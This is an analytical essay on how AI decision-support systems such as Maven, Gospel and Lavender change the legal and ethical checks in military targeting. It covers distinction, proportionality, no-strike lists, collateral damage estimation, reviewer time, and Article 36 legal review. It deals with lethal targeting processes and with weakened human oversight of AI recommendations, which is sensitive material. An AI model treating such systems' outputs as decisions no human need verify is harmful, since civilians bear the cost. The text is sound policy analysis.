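# How AI in military decisions changes the checks that keep operations lawful and ethical

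## The law of attack and the checks that existed before AI

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find, rank and recommend targets, which people then approve or reject. The checks that keep attacks lawful are older and were designed for decisions that people made at human speed. The question is how AI changes those checks and how a commander could verify that an operation remains lawful and ethical.

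International humanitarian law (IHL), which American military documents call the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rules on attack are mainly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

### The rules on attack

The basic rule is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as bombing a whole town quarter because several separate military targets are scattered through it.

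Article 52 protects civilian objects and defines a military objective by a two-part test. The object must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature, but a warehouse usually meets it only if the enemy uses it, or intends to use it, for military purposes, so someone has to find out what is inside. If doubt remains, Article 50 presumes that a person is a civilian, and Article 52 presumes that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use.

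Proportionality concerns the civilians near a lawful target. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the treaty gives no common unit for comparing them. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what was expected beforehand, even if the actual harm turns out to be much greater or smaller.

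Article 57, on precautions in attack, turns these prohibitions into duties for those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

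The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction on protected places and civilian harm, defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible given the information reasonably available at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Under this definition, what the duty requires depends on the time and means available, so a staff with a week and a surveillance drone has to do more than a platoon under fire.

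The United States and Israel, which both figure heavily in the debate about military AI, are not parties to Protocol I. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, which lists 175 ratifications as of June 2025. Customary law still binds both states because it grows out of the general practice of states and does not require a signature. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its online casebook that the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in customary law as well as in the treaty, both for wars between states and for wars against armed groups. These customary rules include distinction, proportionality and precautions. For precautions, Diakonia's *Principle of precautions in attack* cites Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law.

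American documents treat the core duties as binding. In their 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a failure to take feasible precautions, or an attack with excessive civilian harm, as a violation of the law of war. Disagreement is over details. For example, when NATO (2016) issued its targeting doctrine, the United States entered a reservation to a paragraph on distinction and precautions. It did not dispute the duty to minimise the risk to civilians, but held that this duty derives from proportionality rather than distinction.

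### The targeting cycle, with one target followed through it

Armed forces apply these rules through the targeting cycle, a repeated sequence of setting aims, choosing and approving targets, attacking, and assessing the results. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the cycle into six phases. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four. In both versions the phases overlap, and staffs go back and forth between them. The American version is convenient to follow because it is public and detailed. But doctrine describes how the work should go, and practice in war may fall short of it.

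Suppose an enemy brigade is shelling a supply road, and an informant reports that the brigade's ammunition is in a warehouse next to a clinic on the edge of a town. No AI is used.

In the first phase, the joint force commander issues objectives, priorities and criteria for identifying targets, based on guidance from the president and the secretary of defense. This phase also includes rules of engagement, which are orders that define when, where and against whom troops may use force, often more narrowly than the law does. Together, these measures should prevent attacks that may be lawful but are unauthorized or serve no purpose in the plan. In the imagined operation, ammunition stores are a high priority, and the rules of engagement allow strikes inside towns only with guided weapons.

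Most of the factual checking happens in the second phase, target development. An analyst opens an electronic folder for intelligence, planning and legal material on the warehouse, and the staff nominates the warehouse as a target. Intelligence agencies may then vet the nomination. Vetting guards against mischaracterisation (mistaking the site for something it is not) and against overlooking a civilian use alongside the military one. In their targeting doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and advise against requiring it for every target, because that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. An unfavourable reply does not bind the commander. For the warehouse, the vetting analysts discover that two of the three reports in the folder trace back to the same informant. They ask for new imagery, which shows military trucks unloading crates after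 dark.

A validation board or similar body then checks whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war. It is meant to reject targets that are well researched but unlawful or useless. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander and staff on the legal questions at this stage and in later decisions. In this case, the lawyer applies the two-part test from Article 52 and finds that the crates and trucks meet it.

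In addition to target lists, forces keep a no-strike list of protected places they must not attack. The list should keep them from targeting a protected place or overlooking one beside a lawful target. The regional commander approves the list and should appoint a coordinator to manage it. Specialist offices supply the entries; an American medical intelligence centre, for example, keeps the data on health facilities. In the 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that a listed place can lose its protection, as when the enemy uses a school to store weapons, but that a hospital loses protection only after a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time limit. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative may change an entry's status, with exceptions for urgent strikes on places confirmed to be in military use and for troops taking fire from a listed place.

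Of the clinic and the warehouse, only the clinic is on the list. But the new imagery shows that, since its entry was last updated, the clinic has added a wing fifteen metres from the warehouse wall. The coordinator arranges for the entry to be corrected.

In the third phase, capabilities analysis, specialists match weapons to the target. (Each weapon should already have passed a legal review, which Article 36 of the Protocol requires of its parties.) Trained analysts also produce the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm the attack would cause. The American method runs through five questions:

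- Has someone positively identified the target?
- Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
- Would another weapon or another way of attacking spare them and still do the job?
- How many civilian casualties will remain?
- Is that harm excessive for the advantage expected, and does the decision need to go to a higher level?

The method has five levels of analysis, each more specific than the last. Van Hoofstat's slide presentation *Targeting* (2017) illustrates them with distances that shrink from 500 metres at the first level to 20 metres at the fourth. If civilians are still within that distance, the fifth level estimates casualties. For her sample target, an enemy headquarters, the estimates are 250 by day and 12 by night, so the target card is marked "Night time attack only".

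The analyst assesses the warehouse the same way. The clinic's new wing, fifteen metres away, remains too close at every level, so the analyst estimates casualties: 40 by day, when the waiting room is full, and 3 by night. A smaller bomb with a delayed fuze keeps more of the blast inside the building. The analyst adds a warning that the stored shells may explode and throw debris further than the estimate allows for. Such warnings are part of the method. In their instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts to tell the commander the assumptions and uncertainties behind the measures meant to reduce harm, and caution everyone against treating the numbers as exact. Before a strike, they also require imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver if nothing suggests that the surroundings have changed.

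In the fourth phase, the commander approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets. By then the folder holds the intelligence, the choice of weapon and the damage estimate, and the lawyer's advice is available. The commander has to weigh all of it together and take responsibility for the decision, and should catch what the specialists missed because each looked at one part. The president or the secretary of defense may also set a cutoff for expected civilian casualties in a given operation, and a target whose estimate exceeds it needs approval from higher up. If the cutoff here is 5, a daytime strike would need that approval, but a night strike, with an estimate of 3, would not. Being under the cutoff does not make the night strike lawful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine rules out deciding by "a mechanistic or numeric process" alone, so the commander still has to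 judge whether destroying these shells is worth the risk to three people in a clinic. The commander judges that it is and approves a night strike.

In the fifth phase a unit plans and flies the mission. Its planners receive the nominating staff's reasoning along with the coordinates, so they know why the warehouse matters and what lies next to it. They check the target against the latest no-strike list and confirm its identity again, because earlier information may be out of date. On the first night the crew sees families sheltering in the loading bay, reports this and holds its fire, as the duty to suspend an attack requires. The crew strikes the following night, when the bay is empty.

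Even before AI, some targets were checked less thoroughly than this because staffs had less time. Staffs often work within the current 24-hour period on targets that appear at short notice, which doctrine treats as "dynamic" targeting. The same general standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that these targets may reach execution with less supporting detail.

The sixth phase is assessment. Analysts examine whether the attack had its intended effect, and a collateral damage assessment establishes what it did to civilians. This check comes too late to protect the people hurt by an error, but analysts can use it to correct the next estimate. Imagery shows that the warehouse has burned out and that a wall has collapsed in the clinic's new wing. A local official reports that a nurse died.

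That report may lead to an investigation, which lies outside the six phases. Military investigators, and sometimes civilian prosecutors, take statements and examine the folder, the estimate and the strike video. They look for a violation of the law or a fault in the procedure. For example, they may check whether the crew released the bomb the planners had chosen, or whether anybody passed on the warning about the shells. Commanders have a personal reason to start such inquiries, because under the doctrine of command responsibility they can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

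### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapon systems

AI can be used in this process to support decisions or as part of the weapon. An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and makes recommendations to people, who decide whether to act on them. Blanchard and Bruun list its possible functions as describing, predicting and recommending. For the warehouse, that could mean flagging the trucks in the imagery, forecasting the next delivery, or nominating the building as a target.

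An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that sensor readings trigger the strike when they match a general profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not, therefore, choose the specific object or the exact time and place. Such weapons need not contain AI, and some are old. Landmines fit the definition, as do warship guns set to fire automatically at incoming missiles. Apart from mines, most autonomous weapons in service attack objects such as missiles and radars, in places without civilians.

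An autonomous weapon that wrongly identifies a civilian object as military will attack it unless something intervenes. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person accepts the mistake and acts on it, so safety depends on whether people can notice, question and reject a bad recommendation. The two kinds of system are also used at different stages of the targeting cycle. According to Blanchard and Bruun, autonomous weapons operate only during the execution of a mission, while decision-support systems can be used from drawing up target lists through to assessing damage.

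The line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can blur, because the same equipment may fall on either side depending on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air-defence missile, which leaves the engagement to its operator in manual mode but engages the selected target by itself in "auto-fire" mode. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) states that a decision-support system may feed into a weapon, but the result is not an autonomous weapon where there is a human decision-maker. This definition is workable, but it does not specify how much the human must decide, so an officer who approves every recommendation in a few seconds would satisfy it.

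Most of the public debate has nevertheless been about autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014, as Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* recounts, and the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) attributes the focus on them partly to debates in the United Nations expert group on the subject. A machine that kills by itself is also a more dramatic example than a decision-support system, which looked harmless by comparison. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) disputes the common assumption that these tools assist human judgement without influencing it. It argues that systems that identify and nominate targets can reduce the human role in legally significant decisions.

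Their point is hard to dismiss, because in the warehouse example a recommendation can affect almost every judgement made in the cycle before the bomb falls. Decision-support systems have begun to receive more attention. The ICRC leaves them out of its 2026 position paper on autonomous weapons, but it reports sixteen preliminary recommendations on them in its answers to frequently asked questions. There it also accepts that careful use could help protect civilians, for instance by gathering information on where they are.

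### What the checks take for granted

The targeting procedure works only if there are few enough targets for people to examine. The warehouse took up the time of vetting analysts, a board, a lawyer, a damage analyst and a commander, and two nights of a crew's attention. Limited capacity was already the reason for not vetting every target. If nominations multiply without more staff, each target gets less scrutiny, even though every step on the form is still completed. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that AI-driven speed and scale can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. It maintains that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use lack of time as an excuse. That seems the right reading of "feasible", since otherwise an army could reduce its duties by hurrying.

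The checks also depend on reasons that a person can state. If an analyst says that trucks unloaded crates at a site on three nights, a sceptical colleague can ask how old the pictures are and whether the crates could hold flour. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft argues that proportionality analysis and individual criminal responsibility both depend on such reasons, and that an officer who approves an AI-generated target without access to its premises verifies nothing. The second claim goes too far, because the officer can still compare the target with other evidence. But a probability score alone gives the lawyer and the board much less to test than the statement about crates does. Human reasons can also be mistaken or invented afterwards, but someone else can discover this.

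Finally, several reviewers add safety only if they do not all rely on one source. The vetting analysts helped because they noticed that two reports were really one, and then checked imagery for new evidence. Even without AI, this independence was incomplete. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require no-strike lists to be kept in a single national database, and note that automated damage estimation tools depend on accurate plots of those entries. If nobody had looked at a recent photograph of the clinic, both the no-strike check and the casualty estimate would have missed its new wing, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

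## What AI does in targeting and why the points of control move

In the warehouse example, people did all the finding, checking and deciding. AI now does part of that work in several wars. Public knowledge of the systems comes from official statements, company presentations and journalists' anonymous sources, and these accounts disagree most about how carefully people check the software's output. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) reviewed the material available up to September 2024 and cautioned that they could not verify it independently.

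### The known systems

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 because American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. By 2019 the drones had collected more than 4 million hours of video in the Middle East. Thousands of people labelled and catalogued data so that the software could learn to recognise objects.

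Maven now combines satellite and drone imagery, infrared readings, radar signals, location data and electronic communications into a single map. Yellow boxes on the map mark potential targets and blue boxes mark no-strike zones, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained the next steps at a Palantir conference in March 2026, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A commander selects a target on the screen, and Maven proposes the unit best placed to strike it, the munition and the line of attack. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this.

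Since late 2024, Maven has also included large language models, which generate text using patterns learned from large amounts of writing. According to Klare, commanders could ask Anthropic's model Claude to list targets by category, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited other companies. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government acknowledged in a federal lawsuit that it had also used xAI's model Grok in the Iran war.

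Officially, people make every decision to strike. In 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. She said that people double-checked its recommendations, which could mean anything from spending an hour with fresh imagery to glancing at the screen.

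Israel's two best-known targeting systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings, and Lavender, which marks people. The Israeli military acknowledges using both. It says that Gospel quickly extracts intelligence and recommends targets to intelligence researchers, and that operational and legal teams then examine those targets. In a June 2024 statement, it called the two systems "merely tools that help intelligence analysts cross-reference existing intelligence sources". It insisted that human analysts always identify the target.

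Nadibaidze and colleagues summarise a different account of Lavender, from journalists at +972 Magazine and Local Call who relied largely on whistleblowers. In that account, the system drew on surveillance data about Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looked for similar characteristics in everyone else, and scored each person from 1 to 100 on the likelihood of belonging to an armed wing. The Guardian reported in its headline on the story that Lavender had identified 37,000 people.

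According to the journalists' sources, intelligence staff checked samples of the list for the first two weeks of the war. They stopped once a sample had shown 90% accuracy, and the military then treated the list as an order. The only remaining check took about twenty seconds, in which someone made sure that the marked person was male. Another system, Where's Daddy, used phone locations to signal when a listed person had gone home.

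Both accounts could be partly true, because a written procedure may require an analyst and a lawyer while a unit under pressure takes shortcuts. The whistleblowers are anonymous, and the military has an interest in defending its own version. Logs showing how long officers spent on each name would do much to settle the matter. If the reported figures are right, approving all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours, or a little over five working weeks for one officer.

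Less is known about AI targeting in Ukraine. Palantir's chief executive has claimed that its software is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". The company's MetaConstellation tool combines commercial satellite data, heat sensors and drone footage, and users can ask to see a given place at a given time. Griselda, a Ukrainian system, gathers intelligence from satellites, drones, social media and hacked enemy databases. A Ukrainian minister said that the system delivers a report 28 seconds after it is entered.

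Kropyva, the best-established Ukrainian tool, is an artillery application that volunteers developed in 2014 and that 90 to 95% of Ukrainian gunners reportedly use. It may not contain AI, since Nadibaidze and colleagues note that some experts regard such tools as traditional software. A reconnaissance soldier enters a target's coordinates on a tablet, and the application sends them to the nearest battery and does the ballistic calculations. Kropyva therefore saves time after a person has identified the target. Lavender, as the journalists describe it, proposes the targets, so an error in its data can put a civilian on the list before any person has looked at the case.

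### The Iran campaign and the revised American doctrine

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) writes that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help, and that the total reached 13,000 after one month. The White House count, cited by Klare, is over 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the effort was nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

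These numbers are a poor measure of what AI contributed, because they count targets struck, and a target struck on the opening day may have been on a list for years. The pace also does not stand out compared with Gaza, where the Israeli military says it attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days in 2023, about 430 a day.

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that some 5,000 targets were engaged within 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by Grok. The 5,000 total is hard to reconcile with the "more than 2,000" that Bloomberg Government reported on 5 March, after five days of war, unless the larger figure includes Israeli strikes. It is safer not to rely on the Grok figure. The White House maintains that every target was a legitimate military one, but The New York Times and other outlets have reported the destruction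 of civilian facilities, including a girls' school in Minab.

Cooper has said that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Every American regional command already uses Maven, and the Pentagon is making that use permanent. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that a memo from the deputy defense secretary calls for Maven to become a "program of record", which brings stable funding.

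The doctrine is changing too. A successor to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 publication, which supplied the six phases of the warehouse example, was approved in April 2026 but has not been published. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting on internal documents. Under the existing rules, a human operator starts each action. The new text envisages systems in which AI could start some steps of the process under a human supervisor. A defense official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of each engagement.

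That assurance rules out an autonomous weapon, but not software that opens a target folder, fills it and queues it before anyone has asked for it. A supervisor who joins at that point has a different job from an analyst who began with a question. A second-hand summary is not enough to judge how far the new doctrine goes in this direction.

Official public material adds little about AI in targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that the service's targeting doctrine, released on 1 May, incorporates updates from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions, and adds requirements on reducing and responding to civilian harm. The *Quarterly*'s entry on targeting does not mention AI, though its entry on weapons of mass destruction does.

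Targeting is only one military use of AI. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project, launched in March 2025, combines intelligence and sensor data to help commanders plan operations. An earlier American program, Skynet, used phone records to score people in Pakistan on the likelihood that they were couriers for terrorist groups. Such a score could lead to detention as easily as to a drone strike. Nadibaidze and colleagues suggest that tools that help civilian emergency teams prepare for cyberattacks on infrastructure may also suit military networks. Errors matter in all these uses, but a wrongly detained person can be released, while a death in a mistaken strike cannot be reversed.

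### Four changes to the checks

Decision-support systems can change the checks by producing more target nominations, leaving less time to review each one, shifting important choices to an earlier stage, and repeating a single error across many cases.

Armies have wanted more target nominations for years. Israel set up a targeting division in 2019 to find targets faster and in greater numbers. The Israeli military's chief of staff said in 2022 that it was identifying as many targets in a month as it once had in a year. In October 2023, an Israeli colonel said that new targets were coming in faster than the military could attack them. A shortage of targets used to slow a campaign whether or not anyone wanted it to. AI has weakened that limit but not removed it. In July 2026, according to reporting that O'Connor cites, Cooper told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly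 exhausted.

A long target list is not unlawful in itself, since reviewers can reject most of it, but the danger grows when commanders reward volume. A +972 source, describing work with Gospel, said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that American leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

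When a system nominates more targets, the same number of reviewers has less time to check each one. Suppose it nominates 1,000 targets in a day and a hypothetical staff of ten reviewers is on duty at all hours. Together they have 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes per target. If they must confirm what each target is, search the no-strike list and estimate civilian harm, each check gets an average of 4.8 minutes. The actual time would be shorter, because this calculation leaves out meals, handovers and telephone calls. Keeping ten reviewers on duty would also take at least thirty people working eight-hour shifts.

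Woodcock and Dorsey report that the Pentagon aims eventually to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. The same ten reviewers would then have 36 seconds for each target, or 12 seconds for each check. Giving every check a full hour at the original rate of 1,000 targets a day would require 125 reviewers on duty at all times, or the commander could keep the ten reviewers and approve no more than 80 targets a day. Before an operation begins, a commander can do this calculation with actual numbers to see whether reviewers will have enough time for a real review.

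The average hides some variation. A radar station in the desert needs less scrutiny than a warehouse next to a clinic, and sensible reviewers would divide their time accordingly. But they have to know which cases are difficult, and a site with an out-of-date entry can look easy.

The third change is harder to see from the command post because it involves choices made long before the operation. If software, rather than an informant, had drawn attention to the warehouse, developers would already have chosen which imagery and intercepts to include in its data and how old they could be. Other people would have labelled past examples, deciding which sites counted as ammunition stores. Somebody would also have set the score above which a site appears on an analyst's list. Lowering that threshold from 90 to 70 adds weaker cases, and a hurried reviewer may treat them like the strong ones.

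These choices come close to legal judgements. The threshold sets in advance how much doubt will keep a name off the list, which bears directly on the presumption of civilian status. The labels define who counts as a member of an armed group's armed wing. If the people who train a system like Lavender include the group's drivers and clerks, the system will flag people who resemble them. An officer approving one name a year later can't tell that the system was trained this way.

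Replacing the language model inside Maven is the same kind of choice, because a new model may rank the same sites differently while the screen looks unchanged. Human planning staffs were never fully transparent either, but they brought together people with different expertise who could object. An analyst named Clark makes this point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, saying that such groups have built-in checks and balances and that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision.

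Finally, AI can repeat one mistake across many targets. An analyst who mistakes a bakery for an ammunition store because trucks unload there at night makes one bad nomination, but a system that has learned the same false sign may nominate every bakery in the region with night deliveries. Errors can also come from the records the system reads. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI can turn outdated entries into targets at scale while leaving people fewer chances to spot them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error.

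According to the reported figures, Lavender marked 37,000 people, and a sample check found it 90% accurate. If that accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly. A sample can show roughly how many errors a list contains, but not which people they affect. When many errors come from the same false sign, whoever finds it can correct it everywhere at once, whereas scattered human mistakes have to be found one at a time.

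### Whether control can rest on the final approval

Many researchers conclude from changes like these that armed forces must exercise control over the whole life of a system, from design and testing to use and later assessment. They argue that the officer who approves a strike did not choose the data, labels or threshold, usually cannot see them, and has no time to reconstruct them. If those choices are wrong, the officer will often approve the result anyway, so someone has to check them where they are made.

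Woodcock and Dorsey argue that people remain in the process but increasingly approve outputs instead of questioning the intelligence behind them. They defend friction, the delays that armies try to eliminate, because it gives people time to verify and doubt. Bode (2026), in remarks prepared for a United Nations exchange on military AI, defines human agency as "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes". She observes that participants in the international debate have begun to treat sufficient capacity to exercise agency as a possible condition for complying with IHL. An officer who has twenty seconds to act on a score has little of that capacity. Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues address the same concern across the life cycle of military AI systems in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*.

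Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) describes this cycle as repeatedly returning to earlier stages, because many of the risks arise from how people, organisations and software interact, and developers cannot foresee them all. A threshold that worked in tests may be wrong after the enemy changes its habits or a headquarters doubles its tempo. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* places the main difficulty with decision-support systems more in their use than in their design, because the volume of output makes compliance harder. On that view, limiting the number of targets nominated each day could matter as much as improving the algorithm.

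US procurement rules do not guarantee an early check on whether humans can meaningfully oversee a targeting AI. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's software acquisition rules to an imagined program for such a system. The program manager would have extensive guidance on responsible AI, but the rules contain no fixed step for verifying that the design makes meaningful human oversight technically possible before the program moves from planning to execution. A conscientious manager could still insist on that check.

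The opposing view is that the law already puts the duty where it belongs, on the person who decides. The commentator Husain told Fortune (2026) that the laws of armed conflict hold that person accountable whatever the level of automation. In Task & Purpose, David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the sequence leading to a strike from AI that controls it. On this view, if a person truly decides, the source of a target nomination matters no more than it did when the source was an informant.

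This is right about the duty. An officer cannot use the software's recommendation of a target as a defence, and a life-cycle approach would do harm if it spread responsibility so thinly that nobody held any. But an officer who is accountable for an error may still be unable to detect it. The law also covers decisions made before the last one, since Article 57 binds those who plan an attack, and Blanchard and Bruun note that the decision to use force can originate well before the mission.

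How well the final approval works as a check depends on what the officer is able to do. An officer who has time, authority to refuse and outside evidence, such as the new imagery of the warehouse, can catch a bad nomination without understanding the algorithm. Some errors can only be found by a late check. Inspecting the training data would not have revealed the families sheltering in the loading bay, for example. But the crew would have struggled to discover that the same system was nominating bakeries elsewhere. An armed force therefore needs controls on data and thresholds to catch recurring errors, as well as checks just before an attack to pick up local or recent facts.

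### Whether AI could make attacks more careful

One argument for using AI to aid compliance is that people make serious mistakes without it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor recounts that investigators later blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Software that sorted the information faster might have helped the crew. In Task & Purpose, the retired general Joseph Votel supports using AI in target selection because it can process huge amounts of data much faster than people can.

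Faster intelligence has already protected American aircrews. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan cites a general's estimate that AI cut the time for sending threat intelligence to a cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds. The same speed could protect civilians if crews were warned that people had just entered a building. Maven's blue boxes could also help protect civilians, since they show no-strike zones to the officer choosing a target.

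Staff could also use the time saved in assembling a folder to check it. If the ten reviewers in the earlier calculation received 100 nominations a day instead of 1,000, they would have 144 minutes for each. The benefit disappears if the commander uses the saved time to process more targets, and the public record mostly suggests that this is what happens. Feldstein told O'Connor that armed forces currently deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

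Woodcock and Dorsey reject comparing how many mistakes software and people make, because in practice they produce the result together. A system that recognises vehicles better than an analyst could still make attacks less careful if the analyst stopped looking. The useful comparison is between a staff with the system and the same staff without it, with the same number of targets and the same time for review.

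Lewis, who has spent years working on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features to prevent it and so do not get them. He added that without assessing operations that involve AI, nobody can say whether the tools are making things better or worse. A force could start with an exercise in which half its review teams use a tool that searches for schools and clinics near each nominated target, then count how many of these sites each half missed.

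## Legal review and testing before a system is used

Before armed forces put a new system into service, their lawyers examine whether international law permits its use, and engineers and soldiers test whether it works. Everyone later in the targeting cycle relies on the results. The lawyer who advised on the warehouse, for example, assumed that somebody had already approved the bomb. If software had nominated the warehouse, the lawyer would also have had to assume that somebody had examined the software, which the law requires much less clearly than it requires a review of the bomb.

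### The Article 36 review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty also applies when a state buys a finished product, so the state cannot leave the question to the manufacturer.

Reviewers usually begin with specific bans. Treaties outlaw chemical and biological weapons and blinding lasers, and many states have renounced anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Reviewers then turn to the general rules, which prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, or would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. They also consider how the armed force plans to use the weapon.

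A review can end in an outright ban or in approval with conditions, such as no use in towns. Conditions are especially important for software because few programs would be unlawful everywhere. Reviewers assess the expected use and don't have to foresee every misuse. Their approval does not make any particular attack lawful, so someone still has to check each target.

Article 36 of the Protocol leaves the review procedure to each state. It specifies no reviewing body, and states need not publish or share their findings. Sweden and the United States set up their reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol. Article 36 does not bind the United States, but US policy requires reviews, which lawyers in the military services carry out. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires the services to have lawyers review any purchase or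 modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon for consistency with domestic and international law.

### Whether decision-support software needs a review

One argument for reviewing decision-support systems is the wording of Article 36, which lists means and methods alongside weapons. Those words would add little if they covered only munitions. Under the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006), they include the way a force plans to use its weapons under its doctrine and procedures. A procedure in which software scores a whole population and officers approve each name in twenty seconds, as journalists' sources described Lavender, looks like a method of warfare in this sense. Another argument is that a review is meant to find legal problems before they kill anyone. Lawyers who review only a guided bomb miss the component that does most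 to determine whether it hits a barracks or a bakery.

The case against legal review of this software is that software on a screen injures nobody. Staffs have always planned attacks with maps, radios and spreadsheets, and few lawyers would call a spreadsheet a means of warfare. It is also unclear what reviewers could find. Bad advice does not itself violate IHL, which forbids certain attacks, and whether an attack based on the software's advice is lawful depends on what the officer does with it. A reviewer assessing Maven in the abstract might conclude only that its lawfulness depends on how officers use it. Small legal offices could also end up signing forms for weekly software updates, which would leave less time to review actual weapons.

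The comparison with maps works for software that displays information, but it is weaker for software that nominates targets. It would be sensible to review any system that marks particular people or objects as targets, or estimates the harm of attacking them. Article 36 covers whether use would be prohibited in some circumstances as well as in all, so a reviewer could approve a system on condition that officers have a minimum time for each target and a second source of evidence. Even a state that considers the treaty inapplicable has a reason to find out how often its software is wrong, because it must do everything feasible to verify targets.

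States rarely publish their legal reviews, so it is hard to establish which of them review such systems anyway. Australia's instruction on legal reviews, as the ICRC guide quoted it in 2006, counted "targeting devices" among weapons, which gives its lawyers a basis for examining targeting software. The US Air Force reviews cyber capabilities as well as weapons. Neither practice proves that lawyers have reviewed a system like Maven.

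### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, requires their design to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

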